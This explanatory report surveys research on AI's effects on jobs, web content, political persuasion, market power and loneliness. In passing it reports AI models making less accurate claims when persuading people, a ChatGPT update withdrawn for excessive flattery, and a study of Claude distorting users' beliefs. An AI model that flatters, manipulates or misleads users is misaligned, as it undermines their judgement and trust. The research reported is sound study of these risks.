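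The choice of exposure measure probably explains less of the disagreement. Yin and Ogut showed that this choice can reverse a result when the measure is based on one company's conversations. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five alternative measures, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13% with each.

### Fewer hires but as many jobs in France

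Evidence from France is similar. In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, the central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found that permanent hires of young people since the end of 2022 have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. The analysis covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

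Yet firms that report intensive use of AI do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. The two findings can both be true partly because fewer contracts are ending too. If a firm used to hire ten people a year and lose ten, and now hires seven and loses seven, its workforce stays the same size, but it hires three fewer people each year. The 75,000 is therefore a number of hires, not of jobs lost. The two findings also come from different comparisons, one between occupations and the other between firms, so neither disproves the other on its own.

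US hiring and departures have also slowed across age groups and levels of AI exposure. A general slowdown is hardest on people who have no job yet, whether or not AI is the cause. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in June, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), that empirical studies could not determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time had passed and few firms had adopted AI.

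### What companies say about their own hiring

Interviews can capture employers' reasons for not hiring, which statistics rarely include. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 US companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after giving the checks to an AI agent.

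These accounts describe how AI could produce the pattern in the payroll data. They also identify contractors as a group that US employment statistics miss. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, contractors, especially those abroad, were among the first to lose work.

But the two-thirds figure cannot be applied to the whole economy. Every company was a paying customer of Anthropic, and the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent US business. There was no comparison group of companies without AI, and those companies may also have slowed their hiring. Managers may find it more comfortable to attribute slower hiring to AI than to admit that sales are weak. If a company that uses AI takes business from one that doesn't, the jobs lost at the second company would not show up in the interviews.

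Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of existing technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to passages quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The company tripled in size over the same period, so these shares could have fallen without a drop in the number of junior staff or hires. For example, if technical hires rose from 100 to 300 while junior hires stayed at 27, the junior share of hires would fall from 27% to 9%. Anthropic may be an early indicator of changes elsewhere, as its researchers suggest, but few employers combine such rapid growth with such heavy use of AI.

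Spending records give a more systematic view of individual firms. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that the businesses most exposed to AI spent about three cents on AI for each dollar of labour it replaced. The paper notes that this does not show that total demand for labour fell, since demand could grow elsewhere, for instance for people who deploy and maintain AI systems.

### Scenario models

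Economists have no data on jobs in 2030, so they have to rely on assumptions. To build a scenario model, they usually start by dividing work into tasks. They then make assumptions about which tasks AI will take over, at what cost and how soon, and calculate the effects on output, wages and employment.

The same assumption about AI can lead to job losses or job gains, depending on how much sales grow. If a firm has 100 workers and AI takes over 30% of their tasks at almost no cost, 70 people can produce what 100 did. If lower prices then raise sales by 20%, the firm needs 84 workers. If they raise sales by 60%, it needs 112. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for both outcomes. Fortune (2026) reported his view in May that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time, and in June that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology.

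Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't do, wages can rise indefinitely. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. These results follow mathematically from the assumptions, but the model can't be used to determine which assumption is true.

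Scenario models are therefore not measurements, and running one many times doesn't produce new evidence. Earlier forecasts also have a discouraging record. Massenkoff and McCrory recall a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but ten years later most of those jobs had seen healthy growth.

Researchers can use a scenario to test whether a method would detect a given change. Massenkoff and McCrory tested theirs with a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI doubles from 3% to 6%. A rise of that size would have been visible in their data, so they could conclude that it had not happened by early 2026.

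## Information, power and social harm: experiments, surveys and population counts

Governments count the unemployed every month but keep no similar count of people whom a chatbot has misled or made lonely. Researchers who study AI's effects on public information, the distribution of power and mental health therefore have to collect much of their own data.

### How much text AI writes

To estimate how much text AI writes, researchers run a detector, a program that labels text as human or AI-written, over a large sample. Every detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text, so the share it flags is not the true share. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them:

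true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector flags 12% of pages, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The true share of AI-written pages is then (12 − 2) / (90 − 2), or about 11.4%. If the false-positive rate were 10% instead, the true share would be only 2.5%.

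*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured false positives on real web pages. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. They assumed that AI wrote almost nothing published before 2022, so they counted any flag on those older pages as a false positive. Their main detector had a false-positive rate of 1% on test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. A commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, which supports the assumption. The researchers then applied a version of the formula in which the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

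They estimate that about 24% of webpages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The non-English figure is less certain because the detector identified only about 36% of AI text in other languages, and the texts used to test it came from 2023 models and did not include French or Spanish. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, about 9% of which showed signs of AI use.

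These figures do not show that the public is worse informed. The estimate includes pages where AI only corrected the grammar as well as pages where it invented the contents, and nobody checked whether the pages were accurate. It also counts pages rather than readers. AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the sites that other sites link to least, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville, but on only 11.6% of pages from the most central sites and 5.8% of pages on US government (.gov) domains. Much of social media is missing too, because the archive's software cannot reach it.

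### Whether AI changes people's minds

Randomised experiments can show whether people believe what AI tells them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation. Among participants recontacted a month after talking with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

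Models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, and the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people.

A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a later pair of experiments in which researchers asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Talking with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people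 who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Opinion is therefore a poor proxy for behaviour, but most research on AI persuasion has measured only opinion.

These experiments do not show that public knowledge has got worse, because they did not test what participants knew. A person who changes their mind after hearing ten claims, eight of them true, may be better informed than before. The participants were also paid to take part, and both research teams doubt that many people would hold such conversations otherwise. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document work made up 89.5% of users' requests on political subjects in the conversations it examined. People may also be more guarded when they know that an AI is being used to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention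 helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warning a random selection of participants beforehand helped protect them against persuasion.

The counterfactual also differs outside the experiment. The control group in the petition experiments talked with an AI about something neutral, but a voter in an election campaign would hear from other persuaders. If both sides used AI, their effects could partly cancel out. Measuring the net effect would require comparing whole electorates, which no experiment on individuals can do.

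### Market concentration

Many people worry that AI will concentrate power in a few companies. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. If the companies with 30% and 20% merged, the index would rise to 4,200.

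The answer depends on which market is measured. Suppose the four companies sell AI models and need computing power in proportion to their sales. The companies with 40% and 20% shares rent it from one cloud provider, the other two rent from another, and both providers buy their chips from the same manufacturer. The index is then 3,000 for models, 60² + 40² = 5,200 for cloud services and 10,000 for chips.

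Real markets differ in the same way. The table uses estimates from around the end of 2025. The model figures come from Menlo Ventures (an investor in Anthropic), the cloud figures from the market researcher Synergy Research Group, and the chip figures from the research group Epoch AI. Each index is a minimum because it includes only the companies shown.

| What is counted | Largest shares | Index |
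|---|---|---|
| Businesses' spending on language models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | At least 2,770 |
| Spending on cloud infrastructure | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | At least 1,410 |
| Computing power of AI chips | Nvidia more than 60% | At least 3,600 |

Cloud services look the least concentrated, but that figure covers all cloud use, including ordinary websites. The market for AI computing alone may be more concentrated. Shares also change quickly. Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share at 24% a year earlier, so the figures for models may already be out of date.

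Spending is an incomplete measure of use because businesses can download some models and run them on their own computers without paying the developer. The index also treats companies as independent even when they have financial ties. Amazon and Google, for example, compete with Anthropic but also own stakes in it and rent it computing power.

### Power that market shares do not measure

A company can have political influence out of proportion to its sales. US companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying, but this measures their effort, not whether they changed a law. AI could also become a source of influence itself. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) warn that powerful groups with private training methods could gain an advantage in shaping public opinion. But they also trained a small, freely available model to choose more persuasive replies, which raised its effect from about 6 points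 to 9 and made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. If a small, freely available model can be this persuasive, a concentrated market for models need not mean that only a few groups can use AI to persuade.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises a broader concern, that people could lose influence to AI systems without any company seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI does more of the work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each organisation may still have good reason to adopt AI, since it may fall behind its competitors if it refuses. Changes in one area can also reinforce changes in another, for example if companies that depend little on human workers lobby for laws that suit them.

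The argument is hard to test because institutions could adopt a lot of AI and still answer to people. Voters and shareholders can keep legal control over work they no longer do. Labour's share of national income, which many countries publish, is relevant but also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct indicators, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. No such indicator has become an established statistic.

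In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used Claude to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that it might distort an individual user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates on personal subjects such as relationships. Even a low rate can mean many cases when millions of people use a system. The records come from only one company and do not show whether institutions such as hospitals or ministries have come to depend on AI.

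*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of institutions that use AI, such as hospitals that use algorithms to prioritise emergency patients and the World Bank, which uses AI to estimate poverty where data are scarce. Counting such institutions would not show how much they depend on AI. An institution that could return to its old method within a day is much less dependent than one that has dismissed everyone who knew the old method, but both would count as users.

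### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Randomised trials are the strongest evidence on whether chatbots harm the people who use them, but their results depend on what the comparison group does. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Average loneliness fell slightly, but because every participant used a chatbot, the fall could be due to something else, such as the season.

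Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after adjustment for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. Although the trial was randomised, this result is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how much time each participant spent with the chatbot. Some people may have talked to it more because their month was going badly.

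A trial at the University of British Columbia included groups that were not given a chatbot. For two weeks, 296 first-year students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

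This suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a new acquaintance, but not that it makes people lonelier. The comparison may also have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the paired students had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The review also describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot fared better than students without one.

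### What trials miss

Trials of a few weeks cannot detect harm that takes years to develop. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, argue that some psychological harms accumulate over many interactions and do not come from any single reply. Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments to studying diet by measuring one meal. A longer trial would help, but researchers could hardly assign teenagers to years of heavy use, and updates would change the chatbot during the trial.

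Trials also miss effects on people who do not use AI. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution. *Personal exposure* is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for advice. *Ambient exposure* comes from the AI in a person's surroundings, such as algorithms that select their news or decide how long they wait in an emergency department. A trial can give one group a chatbot and withhold it from another, but both groups have the same ambient exposure, so comparing them does not show its effect.

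One person's use of AI can also affect other people. Suppose half the pupils in a school receive a companion chatbot and become 0.3 points lonelier on a four-point scale. Their classmates, who then have fewer friends to spend time with, become 0.2 points lonelier. A trial that compares the two groups would find a harm of only 0.1 points, although the average pupil is 0.25 points lonelier. The spillover would hide most of the harm in this case, whereas with the cover letters on Freelancer.com it could make a benefit appear where there was none.

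### Surveys

Surveys also reach people who do not use AI. Parikh and colleagues analyse a survey of US adults in which 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Surveys can show what people use AI for as well. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

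A survey finding that people who use AI companions are lonelier than others does not show which came first. Chatbots may take up time that young people would have spent with friends, or lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) supports the first explanation, since it links sustained use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But the same statistical link can also arise if people who are withdrawing from others for some other reason use companions more.

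### Monitoring a forum

A survey can only cover problems its designers have thought of. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT to look for unexpected ones. Its software sorts the posts into topics without a list prepared in advance. A researcher then chooses topics to watch, and a statistical test raises an alert when one becomes clearly more common than before. The test limits the chance of a false alarm to 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

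For posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist, the earliest alert came on 29 October 2024. Wide public discussion of emotional reliance on the model began almost six months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. However, Dai and colleagues ran the test when they already knew which topic would matter. The timing also depended on how well the software had defined the topic. With the topics it had learned by March 2023, the test never raised an alert.

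More posts about therapy do not necessarily mean more harm, since about 20% of them also told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Reddit users are younger and more often male than the population, and people post about what they find new or upsetting. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints on the forum involved emotional attachment or support, whereas OpenAI had classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as social or emotional. The forum therefore cannot show how common such use is, but it did show how strongly some people felt about it, which a count of messages would not.

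### Counting incidents

Researchers can count cases of some harms directly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The percentage increase, more than 26,000%, is so large mainly because the starting number was small. The count also depends on how hard analysts search and where they can look, so it is a minimum.

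Counting victims rather than videos, UNICEF estimated in 2026 that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. The figure is based on what children disclosed, so it can include cases that never reached the police or a charity, but it misses children who do not know that such an image exists or do not want to talk about it.

The cause is much clearer here than in research on loneliness, because an AI-generated video could not exist without AI. But a count of videos does not measure how much each one harms the child it depicts. The two figures also cannot be combined, because one video may show several children and the same child may appear in many videos.
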